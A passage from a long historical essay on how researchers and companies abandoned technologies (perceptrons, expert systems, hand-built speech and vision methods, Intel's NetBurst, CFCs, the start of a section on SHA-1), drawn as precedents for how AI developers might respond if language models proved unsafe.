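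Money probably mattered at least as much. An official at the Office of Naval Research told Olazaran that the office had $40,000 or $50,000 to give when ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. ARPA had chosen symbolic AI. Then the Mansfield amendment to the 1970 defence budget limited military funding to research with a direct military use. After Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971, a colleague at Cornell said that his grants had "melted like summer snow". Rosenblatt himself never gave up the approach, and until his final years he was working on a perceptron called Tobermory that was meant to see, hear and speak.

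In the official story, Minsky and Papert had shown that neural networks had to be abandoned, although their proof was about one-layer networks. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) argues that this story was a product of the rise of symbolic AI. Symbolic AI by then had its own funding and authorities, and a proof that the rival approach was hopeless helped justify its position.

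Olazaran's argument needs some discounting because his thesis assumes from the start that technical superiority cannot explain how a scientific controversy ends, so it is unsurprising that he found social causes. The lack of a procedure for training hidden units was a real obstacle. Back-propagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised in 1986, helped revive the field by solving this problem. It works backwards from the error at the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. But Olazaran's narrower point is convincing. Most AI researchers behaved as though the book had ruled out networks with several layers, although it contained no theorem that did so.

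Neural networks' critics later said more in public about the approach's decline than its supporters did. In a 1981 profile, Minsky joked that *Perceptrons* had been "too good" because he and Papert had solved all the easy problems and left nothing for students. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) admitted that there was "some hostility" behind the research and that it was partly meant to stop money going to misleading applications. He also wrote that people had read the book as proof that neural networks had no future, when it had shown much less. He was still not very impressed with the new networks, one of which had needed 2,232 rounds of training to learn XOR. Neural networks were popular again by 1988, so Papert had an obvious reason to play down his part in their decline.

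Perceptrons therefore came back about 17 years after the book, as networks with more layers and a better training procedure. Today's language models descend from these networks. A small number of researchers had kept working on neural networks through the 1970s, especially in Europe.

### Expert systems

In the 1980s symbolic AI became an industry, and its main product was the expert system, a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. Developers believed that expertise consists largely of such rules, so a computer given enough of them would perform like an expert. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes an example from the 1970s, when researchers asked doctors how they recognise bacterial infections and wrote down the answers as hundreds of rules. The program lacked anything the doctors knew but could not put into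 words.

An expert system of this kind keeps a list of facts about the case it is working on. It looks for rules whose "if" part matches the facts, picks one and carries out the "then" part. That changes the list, so the system repeats these steps until no rule applies or the job is done.

The most famous expert system was XCON, which chose and arranged the parts of computers made by the Digital Equipment Corporation. A typical order had about 90 components, with many restrictions on which ones could go together. One of XCON's rules, slightly simplified, was that if a disk drive with two ports had no controller and two suitable controllers were free, the drive should be connected to both. Digital had already tried and failed to write ordinary programs for this job. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported that Digital began developing XCON with John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University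 in 1978 and put it into use in 1981. XCON came to configure almost every system Digital sold, and saved the company $25 million a year.

According to Time, XCON was for several years the only expert system in commercial use that other companies could judge the technology by. A veteran of the software business recalls in Software Memories' *AI memories* that the quality of other systems varied enormously. At a conference in 1984, a man from United Airlines said that a system for pricing flights was earning the airline more than $100 million a year. The standard demonstration from Teknowledge, a leading vendor, was a wine adviser with about 40 rules.

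XCON worked, but it was hard to maintain. Digital kept introducing new products, and each one could require new rules or changes to old ones. In 1987 Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported that XCON had about 6,200 rules and that roughly half of them changed every year. *XCON*, an undated slide presentation and a weaker source, puts the eventual total above 10,000. A new rule can interfere with any existing rule that applies in the same situation. With 6,200 rules there are about 19 million pairs, and although the great majority never interact, the person adding a rule cannot easily tell which ones will. Digital could afford a team to maintain the rules, but smaller companies that bought expert systems often could not, and their rules went out of date.

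Expert systems were hard to maintain, and most could not learn from their mistakes. But much of what people remember as their collapse was a collapse in the market for specialised computers. Many expert systems were written in Lisp, the favourite language of AI researchers, which ran slowly on ordinary machines. Symbolics, Xerox, Texas Instruments and others therefore sold "Lisp machines" built to run it, usually for tens of thousands of dollars each. By 1987 general-purpose workstations could run Lisp well enough at a much lower price, and sales of Lisp machines fell sharply. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt that year, and Symbolics did in 1993.

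The software could survive the change of hardware. LIMSWiki's *Expert system* notes that vendors such as IntelliCorp and Inference Corporation shifted to developing tools for personal computers. The fortunes of Symbolics were therefore better evidence about workstation prices than about whether if-then rules worked.

Funders also lost patience. In 1987 Jack Schwartz, a mathematician, took charge of the computing office at DARPA (formerly ARPA). He considered expert systems little more than clever programming and cut spending on AI. His judgement was partly technical, but one official's decision could remove support from good projects as well as bad ones.

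Japan's Fifth Generation project was a bet on both a technical approach and special hardware. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched it in 1982 as a ten-year programme under the computer scientist Kazuhiro Fuchi. Its researchers wanted to build computers whose many processors would draw logical conclusions in parallel, and to use them for tasks such as conversation and translation. Early plans called for a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy.

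The project built machines, one of which could have up to 512 processors, and its programming languages interested specialists, but it did not produce computers that could converse or translate as well as people had hoped. Ordinary processors improved so quickly that few customers had a reason to buy unusual machines with little software. When the main programme ended in 1992, after spending roughly $400 million, the ministry offered its software free to anyone. Fuchi complained, much as Rosenblatt had about the newspapers, that outsiders had exaggerated the aims from the beginning and so made the results look worse than they were.

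Other governments and firms had rushed to imitate the Japanese. By the end of 1983 Britain had started the Alvey programme, DARPA had started its Strategic Computing Initiative, and a group of American companies had set up a joint research firm in Texas. They entered at nearly the same time because each feared being left behind. No comparable pressure led them to leave together, and they wound down or changed direction separately, without ever issuing a joint statement that the approach had failed.

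Vendors and customers moved away from expert systems over roughly five years, from 1987 to the early 1990s, and few announced it. Vendors renamed their products, and many customers went back to ordinary software because there was no better AI to buy. Companies still use if-then rules to check loan applications or calculate taxes, often without calling them AI, but large collections of handwritten rules have not come back as a route to general intelligence.

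### Speech recognition and computer vision

Speech researchers changed their approach faster and left a much clearer record. From the 1980s until about 2010, most speech-recognition systems combined two models. A hidden Markov model treated speech as a chain of short sound units and estimated which unit was likely to follow which. A Gaussian-mixture model estimated how well each short slice of the recording matched each unit, by adding several bell-shaped curves. Researchers had spent decades refining this combination and expected progress to come from refining it further.

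The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or wrongly inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (2011), Seide, Li and Yu tested a deep network, meaning one with several hidden layers, on recorded phone calls from a standard test. The word error rate fell from 27.4% with Gaussian mixtures to 18.5%, a reduction of about a third. The networks had up to nine hidden layers and were trained on more than 300 hours of speech, according to a follow-up paper by Seide, Li and colleagues, *Feature engineering in context-dependent deep neural networks for conversational speech transcription* (2011).

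The engineering change was smaller than the result suggests. Seide's team replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a neural network but kept the hidden Markov model. They drew on an idea from around 1990, when researchers tried pairing neural networks with hidden Markov models. Those networks were small, and the computers of the time could not train large ones on enough speech to beat Gaussian mixtures convincingly.

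In November 2012 Hinton and ten co-authors from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM published an overview of the new method, "Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition: The Shared Views of Four Research Groups". They reported that a Gaussian-mixture system needed about 2,000 hours of speech to nearly match a deep network trained on 309 hours. On Google's voice input, deep networks reduced the error rate from 16.0% to 12.3%, although the older system had trained on far more data. The gain was smaller on 50 hours of broadcast news, where the rate fell from 18.8% to 17.5%.

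This paper comes closest, in the history of AI, to a joint public statement by competitors that a standard method had been overtaken. The researchers had succeeded with neural networks and were reporting good news rather than admitting failure. But three of the groups belonged to companies that had invested heavily in the older method, and the companies let them publish the comparison. The companies had little reason to hide it, because they could replace the weaker component and improve their products.

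Computer vision changed even faster. Before 2012, researchers designed "features" by hand, numerical descriptions of things like edges and textures, and then trained a classifier, often a support vector machine, to sort images by them. Most thought progress would come from better features. When Fei-Fei Li began building ImageNet, an enormous collection of labelled photographs, people doubted that the algorithms of the day would benefit from it, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. "People did not believe in data," Li said later. ImageNet received little attention for its first couple of years.

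Li and her colleagues used part of the collection for an annual contest. Each program trained on about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, then made five guesses at the category of each new image. An image counted as an error if all five guesses were wrong. The winners' error rates were 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 Hinton and two students at Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a deep network later named AlexNet and got 15.3%. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team that used hand-designed features, got 26.2%. Domus' *What exactly is Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) gives AlexNet's result as 85% accuracy, against a previous record of 74%.

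AlexNet's lead of nearly 11 percentage points was hard to dismiss, because the previous year's winner had improved the record by only 2.4 and the rules, images and scoring were the same for everyone. AlexNet was a larger version of the convolutional network, an old design that applies the same small filters across the whole image. Yann LeCun had trained such networks to read handwritten digits in 1989. By 2012 researchers had much more data, along with graphics processors that could train a large network in about a week.

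Some sceptics said openly that they had changed their minds, including Jitendra Malik, a prominent vision researcher at Berkeley. He had told Hinton that the vision community would want to see results on the real-world image collections it already used, and Hinton took the advice. In 2013 the vast majority of ImageNet entrants used deep convolutional networks, and the field had gone from one near-consensus to another in only a few years. The Gradient's *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them* complains that it then became difficult to publish anything unrelated to neural networks, and that many AI courses stopped teaching the older techniques.

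In 2016 Google gave up its earlier approach to machine translation in a product that people already used. For about ten years Google Translate had relied mainly on a statistical method that divided a sentence into words and short phrases, looked up likely translations and arranged them in a plausible order. In September 2016 Google began replacing this with a recurrent neural network that processed whole sentences, starting with Chinese to English. Eight language pairs followed in November. Google's researchers reported that human judges, comparing translations of fairly simple sentences, found about 60% fewer errors on average with the new method. Google said that Translate had improved more in one leap than in the previous ten years combined. The company had in effect called its own earlier method obsolete, but it could present the change as an upgrade.

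### Quiet exits and open admissions

The open statements came almost entirely from speech, vision and translation, where a new method had beaten the old one on a test that both sides accepted. Supporters of Gaussian mixtures had reported word error rates for years, so they could hardly reject that measure once a neural network did better on it. Malik had specified in advance what kind of evidence would change his mind.

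Perceptron researchers and their critics never had such a test. Minsky and Papert chose problems that were easy for an ordinary program, and Block answered that those were the wrong problems for a model of human perception, so the dispute could continue indefinitely. The success of expert systems could be measured by the money they saved, but savings and maintenance costs differed between customers, and vendors had little reason to publish their failures, so no single result showed that it was time to abandon them.

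Researchers also found it easier to admit that an approach had failed when a better one was available. A vision researcher who admitted in 2013 that hand-designed features no longer worked best could start training neural networks the following week, with the same images and a graphics card or two. Someone who renounced expert systems in 1990 was declaring much of their own skill obsolete and had no replacement to offer an employer, so it was safer to leave quietly or rename the product.

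Kuhn's rule that scientists need a replacement before they give up a paradigm fits these scientists reasonably well. The Stanford Research Institute group had symbolic AI to move to, while Rosenblatt, who didn't want it, stayed with perceptrons. The rule does not fit funders, since DARPA could cut funding for expert systems without choosing a better way to build them, just as customers could stop buying Lisp machines because ordinary workstations were cheaper. An approach can therefore lose most of its support before its researchers think anyone has refuted it.

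Speech and vision researchers had both a shared test and a successor approach, so their cases cannot show which mattered more. The perceptron case weakly suggests that a successor alone is not enough. The Stanford group had symbolic AI to move to, and apparently still left without publicly judging the approach it was leaving. But symbolic AI was only a partial replacement, because it was a different kind of research from training networks to recognise patterns.

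Researchers and companies that openly gave up a method said that the new one was better, but very few said that they had been wrong to resist it or that the old method had done any harm. These precedents suggest that if another architecture beat transformers on tests that all the leading developers use, the developers would say so within a year or two and advertise the change. An argument that language models are unsafe would put them in a position closer to that of the perceptron researchers, especially if nobody had a safer system that worked as well. They could dispute whether the tests measured the right thing, as Block did, and they would have a far larger business to protect.

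## How Intel reversed its processor design in 2004

When Intel changed course in 2004, it had more to protect than the speech and vision researchers, who could openly give up a method because another was already beating it. Intel was the world's largest chipmaker, it had promised customers ever higher clock speeds, and its main design was less than four years old. It cancelled two processors in development and dropped a third, and its chief executive knelt to apologise.

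### The bet on clock speed

A processor works in time with a clock, and a clock speed of 1 gigahertz (GHz) means a billion ticks a second. Engineers divide the work on each instruction into a series of stages called a pipeline, and each instruction moves along one stage per tick, as on an assembly line. A tick has to last long enough for the slowest stage, so dividing the work into more, smaller stages lets the clock run faster.

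Intel's NetBurst design, which went on sale in the Pentium 4 in November 2000, relied heavily on a long pipeline to reach high clock frequencies. *The Microarchitecture of the Pentium 4 Processor*, by Hinton, Sager and colleagues, describes a pipeline of 20 stages, compared with 10 in Intel's previous design, P6. The first Pentium 4 ran at 1.5 GHz, 1.5 times the frequency of the Pentium III.

Processors with long pipelines lose more time when they guess wrongly which instruction comes next. They have to guess because programs constantly reach branches, where the next instruction depends on a result the processor has not finished computing. The processor carries on from its guess and throws the work away if the guess was wrong. A wrong guess wasted about 20 ticks on the Pentium 4 instead of 10, which was about a third more time even though the ticks were shorter. Hinton and his co-authors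 at Intel acknowledged that 50% more frequency might bring only 30% more performance. They thought the trade-off was still worthwhile, and it was, as long as the frequency could keep rising.

Intel expected clock speeds to rise a long way. The preface to the journal issue in which Intel (2001) presented the Pentium 4 promised "enormous frequency and performance headroom for the future". In 2002 the company was talking about 10 GHz processors, and its president, Paul Otellini, demonstrated a Pentium 4 at 4.7 GHz, as AnandTech later reported.

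### Why smaller transistors stopped staying cool

The bet depended on a regularity known as Dennard scaling. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out how transistors, the tiny switches in a chip, behave when engineers shrink them and lower their voltage in proportion (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*). The power that a chip uses for switching is roughly

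P ≈ αCV²f

where α is the share of the circuits that switch in a typical tick, C is their capacitance (how much charge they take at a given voltage), V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. Suppose a new generation of transistors is 0.7 times as long and wide as the last. The table shows each quantity as a multiple of its old value.

| | Voltage falls in proportion | Voltage stays the same |
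|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | 0.49 | 1 |
| Frequency | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Power per transistor | 0.49 | 1 |
| Transistors per unit of area | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 2.04 |

If the voltage falls with each generation, a new chip has twice as many transistors, each running 43% faster, and gets no hotter. If the voltage stays the same, the heat per square millimetre doubles every generation. Industry never followed the scaling rules exactly, but *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, says that for 30 years designers could count on new technology to rescue their projects.

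By the early 2000s engineers could no longer lower the voltage much. A transistor switches on above a threshold voltage, and it switches quickly only if the supply voltage is well above that threshold, so lowering the supply means lowering the threshold too. But a transistor that is "off" still leaks a little current, and the leak grows roughly tenfold for every tenth of a volt the threshold drops. Current also leaked through the transistors' insulation, which was five or six layers of atoms thick at the most critical points, according to the Kurzweil Library's *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall*, a summary of a New York Times report. Slides by the chip designer Rusu show that leakage also rises with temperature, so a hot chip leaks more and gets even hotter.

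By the same formula, two slower processors can do more work than one fast one for about the same power. Transistors need more voltage to switch faster, so voltage and frequency tend to rise and fall together. Cutting both by 20% reduces switching power to 0.8² × 0.8 = 0.512, or about 51% of its original level. Two of these slower processors, or "cores", on one chip therefore use about 102% of the original power and can do up to 1.6 times the work. Raising both voltage and frequency by 20% increases power by 73% for at most 20% more speed. *Why CPU Frequency Stalled* (Ross, 2008) reports that Intel came to call this trade-off the "fundamental theorem of multicore processors".

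The calculation overstates the benefit of two cores because it leaves out leakage and assumes that all of a program's work can be divided between them. If only half of the work can be divided, the program runs about 7% faster than on the single fast core. If none of it can be, the program runs 20% slower, and much PC software in 2004 was of this kind. Intel's solution to the heat problem therefore created a good deal of work for programmers.

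### From Tejas to Core

Intel tried once more for a higher frequency. In February 2004 it began shipping Prescott, a Pentium 4 with smaller transistors and an even longer pipeline. Its designers knew that raising the frequency was bringing smaller gains. In *The Microarchitecture of the Intel Pentium 4 Processor on 90nm Technology*, Boggs, Baktha and colleagues (2004) wrote that as the frequency rises, a processor spends more of its time waiting for data from memory. They also added a branch-guessing technique after seeing good results from the team behind the Pentium M, an Intel laptop chip built to save power.

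On 7 May 2004, Semiconductor Digest (2004) reported that Intel had dropped Tejas, the planned successor to Prescott, and Jayhawk, a similar chip for servers. Intel brought its dual-core designs forward by 12 to 18 months, according to R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors*. The following week Otellini told analysts that all new processor development would be multi-core.

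Intel kept its plan for a 4 GHz Pentium 4 for another five months. It had first scheduled the chip for the end of 2004, told customers in August to expect it early in 2005, and cancelled it in mid-October. The chip's clock speed would have been only 11% higher than that of the fastest Pentium on sale, which ran at 3.6 GHz. But the Financial Times reporter Simon London (2004), in *Intel cancels plans for faster Pentium chips*, saw the cancellation as the end of a 30-year strategy.

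On 19 October Craig Barrett, the chief executive, told an industry conference in Florida, "We ate crow." Half in jest, he got down on his knees and begged more than 6,000 technology managers for forgiveness, the Taipei Times (2004) reported.

Intel's first dual-core desktop chips arrived in spring 2005 and still used NetBurst. Intel then replaced NetBurst with the Core line, which began with laptop chips in January 2006 and reached desktops that July as the Core 2 Duo. Core grew out of the Pentium M, which descended from P6, the design that Intel had wanted NetBurst to replace. The fastest Core 2 at launch ran at 2.93 GHz and comfortably outperformed a 3.8 GHz Pentium 4.

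### What Intel said about it

Intel's first explanations were bland. One spokesperson talked about "reprioritizing our resources". Another called the change a natural evolution of Hyper-Threading, a feature that lets one core handle two streams of instructions (InternetNews' *Intel Changes Course on Desktop, Server Chips*). A third, quoted by IT World Canada, denied that engineering or manufacturing difficulties had anything to do with the cancellation.

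A week later Otellini was more candid, saying that Intel had made a "hard right-hand turn" because of "thermal considerations". It would otherwise have hit a "power wall", he said, because nobody could ship 150-watt desktop processors (CRN's *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion*). He also insisted that Prescott was not at the end of its line. In an October interview with Gibson (2004, *Intels Barrett*), Barrett called the 4 GHz Prescott "the tail end of that architecture".

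The first week's statements suggested only a change of schedule, and the cancelled chips were much better evidence that Intel had reversed its design. Even Barrett's apology admitted only a missed target and poor execution, and merely implied that Intel had chosen a bad design in 2000. According to *Intel CEO* (Pallatto, 2004), he told the conference that he had to eat crow on a "public commitment" to 4 GHz. He complained elsewhere that managers had become too relaxed, and he presented the move away from clock speed as something the whole industry had recognised.

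### Why rivals moved without an agreement

Intel was late to dual-core processors. IBM already had a dual-core version of its Power server chip, and AMD, Intel's main competitor in PC processors, demonstrated dual-core Opteron chips about a week before Intel demonstrated its own in September 2004. Sun Microsystems was planning a server chip with up to eight cores. AMD had also argued for years that clock speed was a poor measure of performance, and it sold its processors under model numbers rather than clock speeds.

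All these firms faced the same physical limits. AMD's transistors leaked current too, and *Intel Abandons 4GHz Pentium Plans* (Singer, 2004) reported that heat was pushing both companies towards two cores. Each firm also benefited from the move whether or not the others made it. A competitor that secretly kept raising clock speeds would have ended up with a hotter chip, so no firm needed the others to promise restraint. Otellini welcomed AMD's move, telling reporters it showed Intel had "picked the right direction" (CRN's *Intel's Wave Of The Future*).

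Microsoft made the change easier. On the day of Barrett's apology, it announced that it would charge for software per processor package, however many cores were inside. Charging per core would have penalised customers for buying the new chips. The chipmakers did not have to negotiate a common plan to get this decision from Microsoft.

### The six tests applied to NetBurst

The tests for distinguishing a fix from a paradigm change mostly suggest that Intel changed paradigm. It kept its instruction set (the basic commands that PC software uses), its factories and its use of branch prediction (guessing which instructions a program will run next). But it stopped measuring progress by clock speed, and it had already introduced model numbers so that customers would rely less on clock speed when comparing chips.

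Excessive heat remained a problem from one chip to the next. The first Pentium 4 used 55 watts, Prescott used around 100, and reports suggested that Tejas would need even more, despite smaller transistors. The problem also grew with capability, since the higher frequencies that gave Intel its extra performance also produced more heat. Rivals with separately designed chips had the same problem. This test fits the end of Dennard scaling better than it fits Intel's NetBurst design, which had a more severe form of a general problem because it needed such high frequencies.

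Intel moved resources quickly. It disbanded one of its most advanced design groups, according to a New York Times report quoted in MacDailyNews' *Intel hits 'thermal wall' with inefficient microprocessors* (2004), and reassigned the engineers. Intel lost the development work on two chips and was considerably embarrassed, but it could bear the loss.

As with the move to transformers, whether Intel abandoned its approach depends on which approach is meant. Intel abandoned NetBurst, but it replaced only one layer of the PC processor. In May 2004 an observer could not have been sure that Intel would abandon even NetBurst, because the company was still defending Prescott and planning dual-core chips based on the same design.

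### Itanium, Spectre and Meltdown

The same executives were much slower to give up Itanium, a server processor Intel had developed with Hewlett-Packard (HP). While a program is running, most processors determine which instructions they can carry out at the same time. Itanium left this to the compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions beforehand. It also used a new instruction set, so existing PC software ran badly on it. AMD instead extended the old instruction set to 64 bits, which let programs use far more memory. Its chips still ran old programs at full speed.

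The New York Times (2004) reported that Itanium sales had fallen short of expectations since the chip's launch in 2001. Intel shipped a little over 100,000 of the chips in 2003. Yet in the October 2004 interview in which he dismissed Prescott's architecture, Barrett called Itanium "a very viable competitor" in large servers. *Intel Plots Comeback* (Corcoran, 2007) described Itanium as a billion-dollar gamble that had failed to pay off, but Intel kept shipping the processors until 2021.

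HP had customers whose software ran on little besides Itanium. Court documents from HP's dispute with Oracle showed that HP had agreed to pay Intel about $690 million to keep the line going until 2017. Because HP was paying and no physical limit forced a decision, Intel could let Itanium decline gradually without ever announcing a reversal.

Spectre and Meltdown, two families of security flaws that researchers disclosed in January 2018, were more fundamental than any of NetBurst's problems. They came from the guessing described above. When a processor guesses wrongly, it discards the results but leaves traces in the cache, a small store of recently used data. An attacker can time how quickly the processor fetches different pieces of data to work out which are in the cache, and from that infer passwords or other secrets. Meltdown mainly affected Intel's chips, while Spectre affected Intel,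 AMD and Arm designs.

Chipmakers kept building processors that run instructions before it is certain they are needed, because doing without this would have made processors far slower and no manufacturer had a fast alternative. Operating-system makers separated the system's memory more strictly from that of ordinary programs, chipmakers issued updates, and later chips included hardware protections. The patches slowed many tasks by a few per cent and some server workloads by considerably more. Researchers kept finding related flaws for years.

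After Google's researchers warned Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017, the companies coordinated in secret for months to prepare patches before the disclosure. The fault was serious, and it recurred after repair and affected every major designer, which are two of the signs of a deep problem. The industry still kept the design and repaired it jointly. This may be a closer precedent than NetBurst for an AI safety problem if developers have no good replacement for their technical approach.

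### What made the admission affordable

Intel could drop NetBurst mainly because it already had a better design in the Pentium M. That chip was on sale, Intel's own engineers had designed it, and the same factories could make its successors. PC manufacturers would need to change very little, according to Intel, and customers could keep their software. Intel said it would redeploy its engineers without job losses. Itanium's customers had no similarly easy way to switch processors, and in 2018 there was no replacement for speculative execution, in which a processor guesses which instructions it will need to run.

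Intel was also very profitable, making $1.91 billion in its latest quarter, up 15% on the year before. Its shares had fallen 34% in 2004 by the time of the apology, but excess inventory and trouble with other products contributed to the fall. Barrett was 65 and due to hand over to Otellini in May 2005, so he had less to lose than a chief executive with ten years ahead of him.

Finally, Intel could hardly hide the failure, because it had promised a chip of a particular speed by a particular date and anyone could see that it hadn't arrived. AI developers seldom make such precise promises about their architecture. Their data centres could remain useful after a change of design, much as Intel's factories did, but a developer would also need a working alternative, as Intel had in the Pentium M, before it could drop the old design as easily.

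## How whole industries gave up a technology together

Intel and its rivals moved to multi-core processors separately, because each gained by moving. Getting firms to withdraw together is harder when the technology still works well for them and the harm falls on other people, since a firm that withdraws on its own may lose customers to a competitor.

Chemical companies gave up CFCs, the gases in old refrigerators and spray cans, and software companies gave up SHA-1, a formula that protected digital signatures. In 2024 a group of biologists called for an end to work towards "mirror life" before anyone had created it. In June 2020 IBM, Amazon and Microsoft backed away from police face recognition within four days of each other, with no agreement between them.

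### CFCs and the ozone layer

General Motors' laboratories developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the 1920s. They were cheap and non-toxic, so manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, blow insulating foam and clean electronics. DuPont sold them as Freon. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), DuPont had more than half of America's CFC production capacity in the mid-1970s and nearly a quarter of the world's.

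In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California at Irvine, worked out what happens to these gases after they escape. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom (Cl) then reacts with ozone (O₃), the gas that shields the earth from ultraviolet light:

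Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years. At the production rates of the time, concentrations would eventually reach 10 to 30 times their existing level. The gases also take years to drift upwards, so the damage would keep growing for a while even after production stopped. That was a strong reason to act before anyone had measured a loss of ozone, but in 1974 the case was still entirely theoretical.

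DuPont asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years while it and other companies paid for research. It said industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people. It also promised in newspaper advertisements and before Congress to stop making the chemicals if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health.

Customers were the first to give up CFCs. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced that it would stop using them in its sprays. Other large companies followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The US government banned most aerosol uses in 1978. European governments did not, so European producers kept selling CFCs for sprays, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. The American producers also had partly idle factories, which kept prices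 and profits low. Afterwards, DuPont insisted that any further rules should be international.

Then the evidence seemed to weaken. Reports from the US National Academy of Sciences in 1982 and 1983 lowered the expected ozone loss from 10–15% to 2–4%. DuPont's scientists had identified several possible substitutes by the late 1970s, but these were too toxic or too expensive, and the company stopped funding the research. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, wrote that the substitutes could never have competed on price.

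In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Nobody had predicted a loss of that size or speed, and it changed the politics even though researchers disagreed about whether chlorine or natural changes in the air were causing it. Regulators were also under legal pressure, because the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had sued the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for failing to act on CFCs. According to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, the settlement required the agency to decide on domestic production by 1986, and American companies would be at a disadvantage if they alone faced a ban.

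In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, calculated that the expected growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested. In September DuPont changed its position and said it would support worldwide limits. A year later, while the cause of the ozone hole was still in dispute, governments agreed on the first binding limits in the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve consumption of the main CFCs within about ten years. Hoffman and Wells point out in *Environmental regulations on chlorofluorocarbons* that early findings of global ozone loss already existed, but the negotiators did not take them into account.

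### DuPont's reversal in March 1988

On 22 February 1988 three US senators asked DuPont to honour its old promise and stop making CFCs. DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, refused on 4 March. He repeated the promise but wrote that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions".

In mid-March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists assembled by NASA, reviewed the measurements and reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7–3%, and by up to 6% in winter. DuPont announced a complete phase-out in a policy statement dated 24 March, 20 days after Heckert's refusal. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* reported that Heckert called the panel's findings "important new information" and gave no date for the end of production.

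By August, DuPont aimed to stop making the two most heavily used CFCs by 2000. The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* reported that Pennwalt and Allied-Signal, two of the other four American producers, had also said they would leave the business but gave no date. In 1990, governments meeting in London replaced the 50% cut with a full phase-out by 2000.

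DuPont's own statements were a poor guide to how fast it could stop making CFCs. In January 1990 it testified that ending production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, a site that collects industry warnings of this kind. Less than two years later it adopted 1996 as its own deadline, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991). It was still making CFCs in 1995, and said the US government had asked it to.

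### New science or commercial advantage

DuPont said it had followed the science. One of its managers told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect during the week of the decision. The timing supports this, since nothing about the market for CFCs changed between 4 March and 24 March. CFCs were also a small enough business for DuPont to give up, at about 2% of its sales (Smith, 1998).

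But the science cannot fully explain the timing of DuPont's decisions. The company had already changed course in 1986, when researchers were still arguing about the hole. C&EN (1988) reported that in September 1987 a research plane flying into the hole found chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the equations above, at about 500 times its normal level while ozone fell sharply. This was strong evidence that chlorine was responsible, yet Heckert refused the senators nearly six months later. McFarland was also on the Ozone Trends Panel, so at least one person at DuPont presumably knew roughly what the panel would report, though he may not have been free to tell the chairman.

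Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on profit. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin margins, while DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Even if customers bought only a third as much at five times the price, revenue would rise by about two-thirds. The substitutes were also difficult to make, so only a few large chemical companies could compete. Customers could afford the higher price because the gas was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. But they would not choose to pay it while anyone still sold CFCs, so DuPont needed a rule that removed CFCs everywhere.

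According to Smith's chronology, DuPont's patents on CFCs expired in the 1940s. Their approaching expiry therefore cannot explain anything the company did in 1986, although people sometimes give it as the reason DuPont supported a ban.

Profit alone doesn't explain this either. DuPont knew of possible substitutes around 1980, yet it organised the opposition to the wider controls the EPA was then proposing. Smith also found that its spending on substitutes stayed below half the company's average rate for research until 1988, after the treaty was signed. If DuPont had planned the ban as a way into a new market, it would probably have prepared earlier.

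Most plausibly, the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation made some limit likely, and DuPont then saw that an international limit could be profitable. By March 1988 it had a tolerable way to leave the business, so one more scientific report was enough to make it announce its exit. One of its vice-presidents also argued that rivals would withdraw first if DuPont waited, and he wanted DuPont to get the credit.

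The profits turned out to be less certain than DuPont had hoped. Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes, which also damaged ozone, though much less than CFCs did. Electronics companies switched to cleaning circuit boards with water, or stopped cleaning them, without waiting for a new DuPont chemical.

For AI developers, the equivalent would be a safer kind of model that only a few of them could build, and a law against selling the cheaper, more dangerous kind. A leading developer might then lobby for the law. Without it, even a developer that had the safer model would have trouble selling it.

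### SHA-1 and the falling cost of an attack

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string called a digest. SHA-1, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) specified in 1995, produces 160-bit digests. A digital signature covers the digest instead of the whole message. If an attacker can find a harmless message and a harmful one with the same digest, known as a collision, they can get someone to sign the first and then attach the signature to the second.

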